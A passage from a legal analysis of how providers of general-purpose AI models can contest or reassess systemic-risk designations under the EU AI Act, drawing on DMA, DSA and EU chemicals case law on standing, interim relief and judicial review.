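The rule would be much harsher for AI developers than for platforms. A platform has up to three years of data on its users by the time it notifies the Commission, but a model provider may have to notify before training ends. If a developer starts a six-month training run on 1 March 2027 and already knows that it will exceed the threshold, the two-week deadline expires on 15 March, when the developer would have only early versions of the model to test.

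The provider could send a forecast, but it would rarely predict a mediocre model, because few companies would spend that much money training one. The Commission should therefore accept test results submitted after training ends, at least if the provider announced the tests in its notification. Under Article 52(2), the provider presents its arguments "with its notification", but the article doesn't expressly prohibit adding evidence later to an argument the provider has already made.

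Part of the Meta judgment supports this. Meta notified the Commission about Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods, on 3 July 2023. On 31 July it limited each user to 20 listings a month in most categories and five for vehicles and property. The Commission gave this change little attention when it designated the service in September. It counted frequent sellers as businesses, and the new limits left Marketplace with no business users by that measure, according to Wolters Kluwer. The court annulled the Marketplace designation.

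The court reasoned that companies must report important changes while the Commission is considering their notification, so the Commission must take those changes into account. But the court was deciding whether Marketplace belonged to a category of service that the DMA covers, not whether a presumption had been rebutted. An AI provider could cite this reasoning most confidently when disputing whether its model is general-purpose.

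### Qualitative designations are different

None of this should determine how the Commission treats a provider's objections before a qualitative designation. The TikTok standard applies to a company trying to overturn a presumption. In a qualitative designation, the Commission has no general presumption in its favour and must show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

Suppose the Commission relies mainly on a 500-question test, and the provider shows that 150 of the questions were in the model's training data. Under the TikTok standard, the provider would have to make it highly plausible that the model isn't equivalent to the leading models. But since the Commission has the burden of proof, the provider should only need to show that the test no longer supports the Commission's conclusion, even if it doesn't know how good its model is.

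The Edge judgment supports keeping the two kinds of designation apart. Opera wanted the Commission to assess Microsoft's rebuttal using the DMA's factors for qualitative designation, such as network effects and lock-in. According to PPC Land, the court refused because the original proposal had used the same criteria for both kinds of designation and the final law didn't, which the court treated as a deliberate choice. The judgment concerned which criteria apply, not the standard of proof, but it would be odd to carry over the strict standard without the presumption that justifies it.

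The court also held that the Commission must investigate diligently even when the company has the burden of rebuttal. It must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained, though it doesn't have to look for everything that might be connected to the case. That duty can hardly be lighter when the Commission has to prove the case itself.

The one partial exception is the presumption that a model has market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users. A provider would need solid evidence to dispute this, but even if the provider failed, the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria.

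### Asking for a reassessment

After a qualitative designation, Article 52(5) lets the provider request a reassessment for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account and "may" decide to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

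Meta, for example, both sued over the DMA designation of Marketplace and asked the Commission to reconsider it. It made the request a few days before it had to start complying with the DMA on 7 March 2024, citing measures it had taken in December and January to keep businesses off the service. The Commission sent three requests for information and withdrew the designation on 23 April 2025, more than 13 months after the request. The AI Act makes providers wait six months after designation before they can ask for a reassessment. The Commission had designated Marketplace on 5 September 2023, so under that rule Meta's request might have come a day or two too early.

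The AI Act sets no deadline for a reassessment, and the provider must comply while it waits. A provider that could clearly show its model had changed might therefore spend well over a year under duties that no longer fit the model.

The procedure a provider can use depends on when the new fact arose. Meta limited listings in July 2023, before the designation, and the court annulled the designation because the Commission hadn't properly considered those limits. Meta's later measures were a reason for withdrawing the designation. If an AI provider removed a dangerous capability a week before the decision, it would have to tell the Commission at once and sue if the Commission ignored the change. If it removed the capability a week after the decision, it would have to wait for the reassessment.

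New evidence of an old fact is harder to classify. Suppose researchers discover two months after the decision that the test questions had leaked into the training data. The Commission might say that no new reason has arisen, because the leak predates the decision. The provider would have the better argument, because it couldn't have raised the problem earlier and Article 52(5) refers to new "reasons", not new facts about the model.

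A reassessment is also a poor substitute for a lawsuit. The provider has about two months to challenge the designation in court, so that deadline passes roughly four months before it can request a reassessment. And if the Commission later withdraws the designation, the withdrawal applies only from then on. The General Court let Meta continue its case over Marketplace after the Commission had withdrawn the designation, because only an annulment would cancel the designation's effects from the beginning. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start should sue, and can still request a reassessment later if circumstances change.

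### When the frontier has moved

The new reason an AI provider is most likely to give is that other companies have released better models, so its own no longer matches the most advanced ones. The provider could make this argument even if it has not changed its model.

The invented Model M, from the example of a well-reasoned decision, scored 82.4%. The best model scored 84.2%, and the Commission allowed a gap of eight points. If the best score then rose by one point a month, the gap would pass eight points after a little over six months, just after the provider could first request a reassessment. If a rival released a model that scored 96%, the gap would be 13.6 points, too large for a margin of error of about four points to explain.

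The provider's request should include results from the Commission's original test, repeated on the new models under the same conditions. It should also include results from a harder test, because scores can't exceed 100% and an easy test won't show how far ahead a leading model is. Models released before the designation won't count as new.

The Commission has several possible answers:

- One exceptional new model doesn't move the whole frontier. If the next-best models still score 84% and 83%, Model M remains close to most of the leading group, and the Act refers to "the most advanced models" in the plural.
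- Model M may have improved in use, for example because developers have built better tools for it, which counts under Annex XIII.
- Model M may now have far more users. The Commission could then rely on its impact, though it would have to hear the provider on this new ground.
- The danger hasn't gone away. If Model M could help someone plan a serious cyberattack in March, it can still do so in October.

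The last answer is the hardest to assess. Under Article 52(5), the question is whether the model can "still be considered to present systemic risks", and a better model elsewhere doesn't make Model M any safer. Model M could even be the more dangerous of the two if it is freely downloadable and the new leader has strong safeguards, because an attacker may well choose Model M.

The provider would reply that, under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If Model M no longer has such capabilities, any remaining danger isn't legally a systemic risk. The reassessment must also use the Annex XIII criteria, which concern equivalence and don't measure harm directly.

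Under the wording of the law, the provider probably wins if the Commission designated the model only for its capabilities and the model is now far behind the most advanced ones on several good tests. The legislators chose a relative definition, and the Commission can't easily replace it with a fixed one in an individual decision. That would be an uncomfortable result, since a widely used model could leave the systemic-risk rules while being as dangerous as before. The provider's argument is much weaker if the original decision also relied on the model's impact and its users haven't left.

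The Act gives no similar procedure to the providers who might need it most. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations may have been at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission, so a rebuttal would have been hopeless. Two years later it may be far behind. But a rebuttal has to accompany the notification, which the developer has already made, and Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4). The developer could argue that its model no longer meets the condition in Article 51(1), but the presumption based on training computation would still apply. The Commission could solve the problem for all such models by raising the threshold.

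### If the Commission refuses to look again

If the Commission reassesses a model and keeps the designation, the provider can challenge the new decision in court. It is less certain that the provider can challenge a refusal to reassess.

The Commission would rely on the word "may" in Article 52(5), which seems to let it choose whether to reassess. It would also argue that a refusal merely confirms the original designation. EU courts generally don't let a company use a confirmatory letter to restart an expired deadline, since otherwise a company could write to the Commission whenever it liked and sue over the reply. If the provider's request only repeats what it said before the designation, the Commission would probably win.

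The position changes if the request contains important new facts. EU courts have accepted in other areas that such facts can require an authority to re-examine a final decision, and that a company can challenge a refusal to do so. A refusal also has real consequences for a model provider, because the systemic-risk duties continue to apply. In Apple's iMessage case, by contrast, the Commission classified iMessage as a messaging service under the DMA but later decided not to designate Apple for it, and the General Court found Apple's challenge inadmissible, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026).

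The TikTok appeal could affect this question too. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi that "may" leaves the Commission no choice once a company's arguments are good enough, providers will want to read Article 52(5) the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because under the DMA the company's arguments must already have called the presumption into question, whereas new and detailed reasons under Article 52(5) can still turn out to be wrong. But when those reasons would probably change the outcome if they were right, it is hard to see what legitimate ground the Commission would have for not checking them.

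A provider can therefore probably challenge the Commission's refusal of a request based on new facts. Even if the provider won, the court could annul the refusal but wouldn't remove the designation. The Commission would have to consider the request again and could still keep the model on the list.

If the Commission doesn't answer, the provider can formally call on it to act. If the Commission still hasn't responded after two months, the provider has another two months to sue for failure to act. Article 52(5) helps the provider's case because the Commission "shall" take the request into account, whatever it then decides. If the Commission refuses without reassessing the model, the Act sets no new waiting period, so the provider can send a better-supported request the next day.

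## Taking a designation to the EU courts

To remove the designation itself, a provider must bring an action for annulment before the General Court. It has about ten weeks to file and must comply with the designation in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

### Which acts a provider can challenge

A company can challenge only an act that has binding legal effects and distinctly changes its legal position. A designation qualifies because it triggers the duties in Article 55.

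A provider can probably also challenge the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal. Accepting the rebuttal would have ended the provider's duties, and EU courts generally let a company challenge a refusal if granting its request would have changed its legal position. The Commission could argue that the rejection changes nothing, since the duties applied from the moment the model crossed the computation threshold. A provider that notifies its model without a rebuttal gets no decision to challenge, because the Act classifies the model automatically.

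Companies can't challenge preparatory steps in court, as *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) held in a case about Apple's iMessage. Apple challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage as a messaging service in all three decisions that contained it. The court held that only the operative part of a decision, which states what the Commission has decided, produces legal effects. Judges can normally review the reasons only if the operative part rests on them. The classification imposed no duties on Apple, and the Commission would have to assess iMessage afresh if it reconsidered designating it.

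A provider therefore can't sue over the Commission's preliminary views or a qualified alert. The answer is less clear when one body's decision binds another. An advocate general discussed that problem in *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), which concerned a board decision that a national regulator then had to apply. The case for allowing a challenge to an alert is weaker, because the Commission is free to disagree with the scientific panel.

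The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, so providers can't challenge them directly. But a provider that challenges its designation can still dispute how the guidelines interpret the AI Act, or argue that the scientific panel's alert contained a mistake.

Suppose the Commission declines to designate a protein model but states in its decision that the model is general-purpose. The developer would have a somewhat better argument than Apple had for challenging that statement, because providers of general-purpose models have basic duties even when their models pose no systemic risk. The Commission would answer that the Act, not its statement, imposes those duties, and it would probably win.

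### Filing the case

A provider has two months from the day it receives the decision to sue, plus ten days that the courts' rules add for distance. A provider that receives its designation on 1 June 2027 has until 11 August. ByteDance was designated on 5 September 2023 and sued on 16 November. If it received the decision on 6 September, the day Apple received its own, it filed on the last possible day.

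For outsiders, who don't receive the decision, the time limit normally runs from publication, with 14 extra days if the Commission publishes in the Official Journal. If the decision isn't published, the limit runs from the day the outsider learns of it. The browser company Opera sued five months after the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 11 July 2024* (2024). The AI Act requires only a published list of systemic-risk models, so an outsider may find it hard to tell when the time limit began.

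Article 263 TFEU allows four grounds:

- The Commission lacked the power to act.
- It broke an essential procedural requirement, for example by giving no reasons.
- It infringed the Treaties or another rule of law, which includes misreading "equivalent", getting the facts wrong or making a manifest error of assessment.
- It misused its powers by acting for a hidden purpose, which is very hard to prove.

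Companies usually challenge a designation on several grounds. Meta won its case over Marketplace on two, according to the EU General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission erred in law by relying only on data from the previous three years. It also gave inadequate reasons, because it didn't analyse Meta's new limits on listings and relied on factors that were partly "hypothetical and incomplete".

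The court judges a designation on the facts at the time of the decision, so later changes belong in a request for reassessment.

The provider should put every argument in its application. Opera first criticised the reliability of the Commission's browser statistics when it responded to Microsoft, which had joined the case on the Commission's side. PPC Land reports that the court refused to consider the point because it came too late. An AI provider would have the same problem if it first challenged a benchmark midway through the case, unless the flaw had only just emerged.

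The provider can also request an expedited procedure, in which the court gives the case priority and the parties exchange fewer written arguments. *DMA* (Pingen, 2024) reports that ByteDance received its judgment eight months after suing. This procedure suits a dispute about what "equivalent" means better than one about hundreds of test results, which the provider may need more space to explain.

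The losing side has another two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. A provider could argue that the General Court misread the Act or distorted the evidence, but not merely that it should have weighed the benchmark scores differently.

### Challenging the rules behind the designation

A provider may think the rules behind its designation are unlawful, even if the designation follows them correctly. Article 277 TFEU lets the provider raise that argument in its case against the designation. If the argument succeeds, the court doesn't apply the rule in that case and annuls the designation that depended on it. The rule remains in force, though the legislators would have good reason to change it.

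Amazon went to court to challenge its store's designation as a very large online platform under the DSA. It had reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Pingen (2025) notes in *GC*, so it had little to gain by disputing the count. It argued instead that the criteria for the designation were unlawful. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Case analysis CJEU Amazon T 367 23* (2026), the court rejected objections to the case's admissibility from the Commission, the Council and the consumer group BEUC, then dismissed Amazon's arguments on their merits. Amazon has appealed.

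Apple also challenged one of the duties that follow from a designation. It argued that the DMA's requirement to make the iPhone's operating system work with other companies' products violated its right to property and other rights. The EU General Court refused to examine this argument because a company can use Article 277 only against rules that form the legal basis of the decision or have a direct legal connection with it. The interoperability duty applied because of the designation, but it played no part in deciding whether Apple should be designated.

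A model provider could therefore use its lawsuit to challenge Article 51, Annex XIII or a delegated act that sets a new benchmark, if the Commission relied on them. It couldn't also argue that the testing duties in Article 55 are disproportionate. Apple argued that a company shouldn't have to be found in breach of the law before it can challenge it. The court pointed out that Apple could ask the Commission to examine its compliance measures, which might lead to a decision that Apple could challenge without having broken the law. The AI Act has no closely similar procedure, but a provider could probably argue that the duties are disproportionate when challenging a Commission request under Article 93 to take particular measures, since ignoring such a request can lead to a fine.

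A provider may also be able to challenge a delegated act directly. Suppose the Commission lowers the computation threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations. A provider whose model took 7 × 10^24 operations to train would come under the rules without any further decision, so it could plausibly sue over the delegated act. Waiting would be risky, because a company that could clearly have challenged an act directly may lose the right to challenge it later through Article 277.

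A provider that misses the deadline for challenging its designation normally can't argue after being fined that the designation was unlawful, because Article 277 covers only general rules.

### Why judges can change a fine but not a designation

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined a provider €600 million, the judges could decide that the breach was less serious and set the fine at €400 million themselves.

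The Act doesn't give the EU courts the power to replace the Commission's designation decision with their own. If the judges think the Commission allowed too large a gap between two models, they can annul the decision, but they can't choose a smaller gap and designate the model on that basis. The legislators gave that technical choice to the Commission, though this doesn't settle how closely the judges examine it.

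The EU courts can annul part of a decision if the rest can stand alone. The General Court removed Marketplace from Meta's designation and left Messenger in place. If the Commission designated both the downloadable version of ESM3 and a larger version in one decision, the court could annul only the designation of the downloadable version.

### Can anyone else sue?

Member states and the main EU institutions can challenge a Commission decision without showing that it affects them. Others to whom the decision isn't addressed must show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under the Court's 1963 *Plaumann* judgment, "individually" means that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Few of them pass this test. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of Advocate General* on the test begins with Kafka's story about a man whom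 a doorkeeper won't admit to the law.

Opera had standing to challenge the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It wanted Edge designated because Microsoft would then have had to show Edge users a list of other browsers. Comte (2025) wrote after the hearing that it was unclear who could challenge the Commission's choices, because the DMA gives outsiders no official status in designation cases.

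According to PPC Land, the Commission called Opera a reluctant participant that had answered its questions late and incompletely. The court agreed that the answers were limited, but the DMA had given Opera no better way to take part. Opera also had a lot to lose, since it had about as many users as Edge, had optimised its browser for Windows, and could have reached as many people through the list as already used it. The court accepted Opera's right to sue but ruled against it on the merits.

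A rival AI developer would have a weaker case. Suppose company A pays for systemic-risk testing, while company B has a similar model that falls below the threshold and that the Commission hasn't designated. Designating B would raise B's costs, but it wouldn't give A access to new customers. A would have to show that B's cost advantage substantially harmed A's position, and harmed A more than other rivals. That might be possible if only two or three companies sold comparable models, but A would need good evidence about prices and lost customers.

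Designation would benefit some downstream developers more concretely, because an open-source provider would lose its exemption from giving them technical information. A company that built a medical product on an open-source model could argue that the Commission's refusal to designate the model deprives it of information it needs. This resembles Opera's argument, but the company would struggle to show that the refusal affects it individually, because thousands of other businesses may use the same model.

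Public-interest groups have even less chance. The EU General Court's *Rule of law* (2025) describes how an association of Romanian prosecutors tried to challenge the end of an EU scheme that monitored reforms in Romania. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in a ruling on what counts as direct concern. To show direct concern, a group worried about AI-assisted bioweapons would have to explain how a decision about one company's duties changes its own legal position.

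Such groups can more realistically ask to join someone else's case. BEUC did this on the Commission's side in the Amazon case. ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice* describes how the free-expression group did the same when Stripchat's operator challenged the adult site's DSA designation. A group that joins a case can help defend a designation but can't force the Commission to make one.

All these outsiders would also need a decision to challenge. In the Edge case, the Commission had formally closed an investigation and decided not to designate. Under the AI Act, it can leave a model undesignated without taking any decision. An action for failure to act wouldn't help much, because it requires a duty to act and Article 52(4) provides only that the Commission "may" designate. Even a member state would face this problem.

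Article 89 of the AI Act lets downstream providers complain about infringements. A downstream provider could allege that a model's provider had failed to notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities. The complaint would at least create a record of the downstream provider's participation, but the Act doesn't clearly require the Commission to respond with a decision that the downstream provider could challenge.

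### Asking a judge to suspend the duties

Under Article 278 TFEU, a lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision, because EU acts are presumed lawful until a court annuls them. The provider can ask the President of the General Court for interim relief. Ribera Martínez (2023), in *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court*, sets out the conditions:

- The case must have reasonable substance at first sight.
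- The matter must be urgent, meaning that the company would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- The company's interest in suspension must outweigh the interests on the other side, including the public's.

The company has to meet all of these conditions. Harm is irreparable if neither money nor a later victory in court can make up for it.

ByteDance applied for interim measures on 20 November 2023, four days after it sued. It asked for relief from particular duties, although Ribera Martínez had expected an all-or-nothing request. The *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024) rejected the application on 9 February 2024, less than a month before those duties started.

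ByteDance feared that it would have to reveal how it profiles TikTok users. The President noted that the detailed description would go only to the Commission, which would pass it to the EU's data protection board. ByteDance also had to publish an overview, but it would write the overview itself and could leave out business secrets. The company hadn't specified what information was at risk or how valuable it was to competitors. If the Commission later demanded too much disclosure, ByteDance could challenge that demand separately.

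ByteDance's other argument was that the DMA's limits on combining personal data would stop it from using TikTok's data to enter a new market, whose name is redacted in the public version of the order. It called the possible harm "existential" but said that nobody could quantify the exact impact. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*, the company did not assert serious and irreparable financial harm, let alone prove it. The President therefore rejected the application for lack of urgency, without considering the strength of ByteDance's case or the public interest. ByteDance did get the expedited procedure, as Ribera Martínez (2024) reports in *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures*.

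According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the DSA to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that order after the Commission appealed. Pornhub and XVideos, two adult sites, asked for relief from the same duty but did not get it.

A model provider would have to explain which Article 55 duties cause harm that it can't undo:

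| Duty | Harm the provider might claim | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model and managing its risks | Cost and staff time | Money can normally make up for this |
| Reporting serious incidents | Loss of business secrets | The reports go to officials who must keep secrets, not to competitors |
| Protecting the model against theft | Cost of new security | Money can make up for this, and the provider keeps the better security |
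| Reducing risks by restricting a feature or delaying an update | Customers move to a rival and don't come back | Possible, but the provider needs figures and must show that no milder measure would do |

A small company has the best chance of getting interim relief. If testing cost €4 million and the company had €3 million left, it might not survive until the judgment. It would need accounts and forecasts to prove this. Judges also consider the resources of the company's group, so a subsidiary of a rich parent couldn't rely on its own lack of money.

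The public interest could then become decisive. Suppose the judge suspends the duties for eight months and the provider releases the model's weights during that time. Even if the Commission later wins the case, nobody can recall the copies. That possibility weighs heavily against suspension when the Commission has good evidence that the model is dangerous, but much less when it can show only that it is unsure.

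A judge can suspend some of the duties and leave the others in force. For example, the order could suspend an expensive testing programme but keep incident reporting and protection against theft in place. It could also make the suspension conditional on the provider not releasing the weights.

A model provider has less time than ByteDance had. The DMA gave ByteDance six months to comply, and the President took 81 days to decide on its application for interim measures. The AI Act has no such transition period for a newly designated model, so the provider should apply at once and ask for a provisional suspension until the judge has decided, which the court's rules allow. For older models, the harm probably won't be imminent until the duties begin to apply in August 2027.

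### What an annulment does

An annulled designation is treated as if it had never existed, so any fine for breaking the systemic-risk rules loses its main legal basis. The annulment doesn't automatically cancel the fine, however, so the provider should still challenge the fine within the separate deadline for doing so.

To recover what it spent on compliance, the provider would have to claim damages separately and show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which is harder than showing that the decision was unlawful.

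The Commission must do whatever is necessary to comply with the judgment. If it corrects the fault and designates the model again, the new decision would normally apply only from its own date.

A court can also annul a decision but keep some of its effects in place under Article 264 TFEU. The General Court did this in September 2025 in *TikTok Technology v Commission* and a parallel case brought by Meta. It annulled the decisions setting the annual fees that the two companies pay for the Commission's supervision of very large platforms under the DSA, but temporarily kept the decisions' effects. The Commission set further fees in November 2025, and Stripchat's operator has sued over its fee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*.

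Judges could use the same power for a model. Suppose they annul a designation because the Commission never showed the provider an important test result, but the remaining evidence suggests that the model could help with cyberattacks. They could keep the duties in force for six months while the Commission holds a proper hearing, so the provider would still have to comply despite winning the case. Keeping the duties in force is defensible when the fault is procedural, but hard to justify if the court has found that the evidence doesn't support the designation.

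### If the model is no longer on the market

If a provider replaces its model before the court decides, it must show that it would still benefit from an annulment. The judges have to check this even if the Commission doesn't raise it.

Meta was able to continue its case over Marketplace after the Commission withdrew the designation, although the annulment then had little practical effect, as Euronews noted in *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026). The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains more generally that a company may continue such a case because an annulment can stop the institution from repeating its mistake and can support a claim for damages.

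Stripchat's operator continued its case after the Commission revoked the site's designation. It argued that new user figures showed the site should never have been designated, according to *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025). The General Court rejected the case in October 2026.

An AI provider would usually have a good reason to continue its case. It may have paid for months of testing, or may face a fine for the period when the model was on sale. If it has released a successor, it can argue that the Commission is likely to apply the same reading of "equivalent" to the new model. Its interest in the case would be much harder to show if it had withdrawn the model a week after the designation, spent nothing on compliance and left the business.

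## How closely judges examine a decision made under uncertainty

If a provider argues that the Commission misjudged its model, the EU courts apply a limited test called manifest error of assessment. The provider has to show that the Commission's conclusion is implausible, or that the Commission overlooked something important in reaching it. Finding an expert who would have reached a different conclusion is not enough by itself.

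The test applies only to complex technical judgements. Judges decide for themselves what the AI Act means, so they don't defer to the Commission on whether "equivalent" covers a model that excels in only one field. They also check for themselves whether the Commission followed the procedure and got simple facts right, such as how many questions a benchmark had. A provider will therefore try to frame its objections as questions of law or procedure, and the Commission will argue that as many of them as possible are technical.

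In *PlasticsEurope v ECHA* (2023), a case about the chemical bisphenol A, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out the limits of judicial review. Judges can't replace an authority's scientific assessment with their own, and the authority has some latitude even in establishing the basic facts. But it must be able to show the court that it actually exercised its discretion, by considering all the relevant factors and circumstances. The makers of coal-tar pitch and titanium dioxide won their cases because an authority hadn't considered all the relevant factors.

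### A dispute about a microscope

The duty to consider everything relevant comes from *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a customs case at the Court of Justice of the European Union that also depended on the meaning of "equivalent". Between 1979 and 1981, a university in Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made one of "equivalent scientific value". German customs first let the microscope in duty-free, but in 1982 they demanded 31,110 marks in duty. The university objected, so customs asked the Commission, which decided in 1983 that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

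The German court hearing the university's case doubted that a limited review was enough. The Court of Justice kept the limited review, but held that procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority has this much latitude. The Commission had to examine all the relevant aspects of the case "carefully and impartially", let the university state its views and give adequate reasons for its decision.

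The Commission had done none of this. It had relied on a group of experts and admitted that it always followed their opinions because it had no other source of information. There was no evidence that the experts knew enough about the university's fields of research or had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to comment on the information the group had, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

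The same duty of care applies to an AI designation. If the Commission relies on the scientific panel's finding that a model matches the leading ones at designing viruses, the panel members who made that finding need to understand virology or have consulted someone who does.

The court also said that the comparison had to reflect the research the university actually planned, because the university knew best which features it needed. Two AI models can likewise be equivalent for one purpose, such as answering exam questions, but not for another, such as running a long software project. The microscope analogy isn't perfect, since customs law was concerned with one buyer's plans, while the AI Act is concerned with a model's capabilities in general.

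The court also said that the authorities could refuse the exemption only if they had established equivalence "for certain". A provider may want to quote this, but the Commission probably does not have to meet that standard today, because the statement concerned a customs exemption and later judgments about uncertain risks do not require certainty.

### What the evidence has to support

The best-known description of what judges check comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). Tetra, which dominated the market for sterile drinks cartons, wanted to merge with Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger, predicting that the new company would use its strength in cartons to dominate bottle equipment by 2005, for example through tied sales or loyalty rebates. The General Court annulled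 the decision, and the Commission lost its appeal to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission's latitude in economic matters doesn't stop judges from reviewing how it interprets economic information. They have to check five things about the evidence, which translate easily into questions about an AI model:

| The evidence must be | What a judge could ask about a designation |
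|---|---|
| Factually accurate | Did the model really score 82%? |
| Reliable | Would it score about the same if somebody else repeated the test? |
| Consistent | If it did well at coding and badly at science, has the Commission explained why? |
| Complete | Did the Commission leave out a test on which the model did badly? |
| Able to support the conclusion | Do these tests show general capability, or only skill at multiple-choice questions? |

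EU courts combine this scrutiny with a search for manifest errors, although the scrutiny sounds much stricter than that search. A judge who finds that an assessment rests on inaccurate or incomplete evidence can conclude that it contains a manifest error.

The court was especially demanding about predictions. The Commission's theory depended on a long chain of causes and effects that were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of its evidence was particularly important. The Commission had to show that the outcome it predicted was plausible, though the court didn't set a minimum probability.

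A finding of equivalence mostly concerns what a model can do now, while a separate finding on risk would be a prediction. The argument that ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, depends on a long causal chain. If such a chain has four links and each is 80% likely to hold, the whole chain holds only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That may still be worrying when the possible harm is a pandemic, but the Commission would need evidence for each link.

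### Bisphenol A and an "equivalent level of concern"

REACH, the main EU regulation on chemicals, has a provision that resembles a qualitative designation. Under the regulation, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a list of "substances of very high concern". Most of the categories in Article 57 have fixed criteria, such as those for substances that cause cancer or that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Article 57(f) adds substances outside those categories if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to "an equivalent level of concern".

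Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic, epoxy resins and the paper for till receipts. In August 2017 Germany's environment agency proposed listing it under Article 57(f) because of its effects on wildlife. ECHA collected comments, and in December a committee of member states agreed unanimously, with four abstentions. ECHA adopted the decision on 3 January 2018.

ECHA had laboratory and animal studies indicating that bisphenol A acts like the hormone oestrogen in some fish and blocks thyroid hormones in some amphibians. It considered these effects severe and irreversible, and said it was difficult to determine a safe level of exposure. PlasticsEurope, the industry association, replied that bisphenol A breaks down quickly and accumulates little, so it couldn't be as worrying as substances that persist and accumulate. The General Court found no manifest error in ECHA's conclusion,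 and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment.

PlasticsEurope also complained that ECHA had ignored four studies. ECHA had considered the relevant parts of two of them, at least indirectly, and the General Court reviewed why ECHA thought the remaining material was irrelevant. Bisphenol A is one of the most studied substances in the world, and ECHA didn't have to include every study. Leaving one out is a manifest error only if the study is reliable and would have made the decision implausible.

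The association also complained that ECHA had relied on weak studies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority may use such studies as long as it gives them less weight. ECHA had based its main findings on more reliable "key studies" and used the weaker ones only as support. The association had now lost four cases about bisphenol A, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EU Court of Justice rules in favor of ECHA*.

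This is encouraging for the Commission, because most evidence about AI models comes from tests that no official body has validated. The Commission could use a small or experimental test to support a finding that rests mainly on better tests. It could also disregard a test for a plausible reason, for example because the test was so easy that good and bad models scored alike.

The judgment is less helpful on the meaning of equivalence. Under REACH, two chemicals can cause the same level of concern for different reasons. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act requires equivalent capabilities or impact, so the Commission has to compare the models themselves. If the Act used the wording of REACH, the Commission could designate a protein model simply because it caused as much concern as a frontier chatbot.

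### Coal-tar pitch

In 2013 the Commission put coal-tar pitch, the residue left after distilling coal tar, in the most severe categories for toxicity to aquatic life. The data didn't allow it to classify the pitch as a whole, so it used a formula in the EU's rules on classifying chemicals. The formula multiplies the concentration *c* of each highly toxic ingredient by a factor *M*, which is larger for more toxic ingredients, and adds up the results. The substance belongs in the most severe category if

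Σ (*M* × *c*) ≥ 25%.

The Commission counted 16 ingredients that together made up 9.2% of the pitch. After weighting, they came to 14,521%, or 581 times the threshold.

However, the formula assumes that the toxic ingredients dissolve completely in water, and pitch hardly dissolves at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017) cites a background document from ECHA's expert committee that gave the maximum solubility of pitch as 0.0014%. That is about 71,000 times lower than the formula assumes. Dividing 14,521% by 71,000 gives roughly 0.2%, far below the 25% threshold.

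Without doing that division, the court compared the two ratios, 581 and 71,000, and concluded that the formula could give the wrong result for such an insoluble substance. It didn't declare the pitch harmless, but it upheld the annulment of the classification because the Commission had the solubility figure and couldn't show that it had taken it into account.

The Commission argued that it had followed the rules exactly, that the formula left it no discretion to consider solubility, and that the toxicity data for each ingredient already reflected solubility indirectly. The court replied that the rules did not prohibit the Commission from considering other relevant factors, and that its duty of care required it to do so. It added that applying the formula mechanically could also understate the danger of a substance with few known ingredients.

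For AI models, the Commission therefore can't treat Annex XIII as a complete checklist. If a model's training data contained the test questions, the Commission has to consider that, even though none of the seven criteria mentions it.

The court also treated the relevance of solubility as a legal question that it could answer itself. Judges could therefore decide that a leak matters and leave the Commission to decide how much it matters. Disclosing a problem in an annex won't be enough for the Commission, since ECHA's experts had done that with the solubility of pitch.

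### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 France proposed classifying it as a carcinogen, and in 2017 ECHA's expert committee supported a milder classification. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powders containing it as suspected of causing cancer when people inhale them.

The classification depended on a study that had found lung tumours. The companies said the lungs in the study might have contained so much dust that they could no longer clear it, which would make the result unreliable. To check this, the committee calculated the dust's volume by dividing its mass by the density of single particles. But tiny particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and a clump is less dense than a single particle. If the clumps are half as dense, the same mass of dust fills twice as much of the lung.

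In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). It held that the committee hadn't considered all the relevant factors and had implausibly found the amount of dust acceptable.

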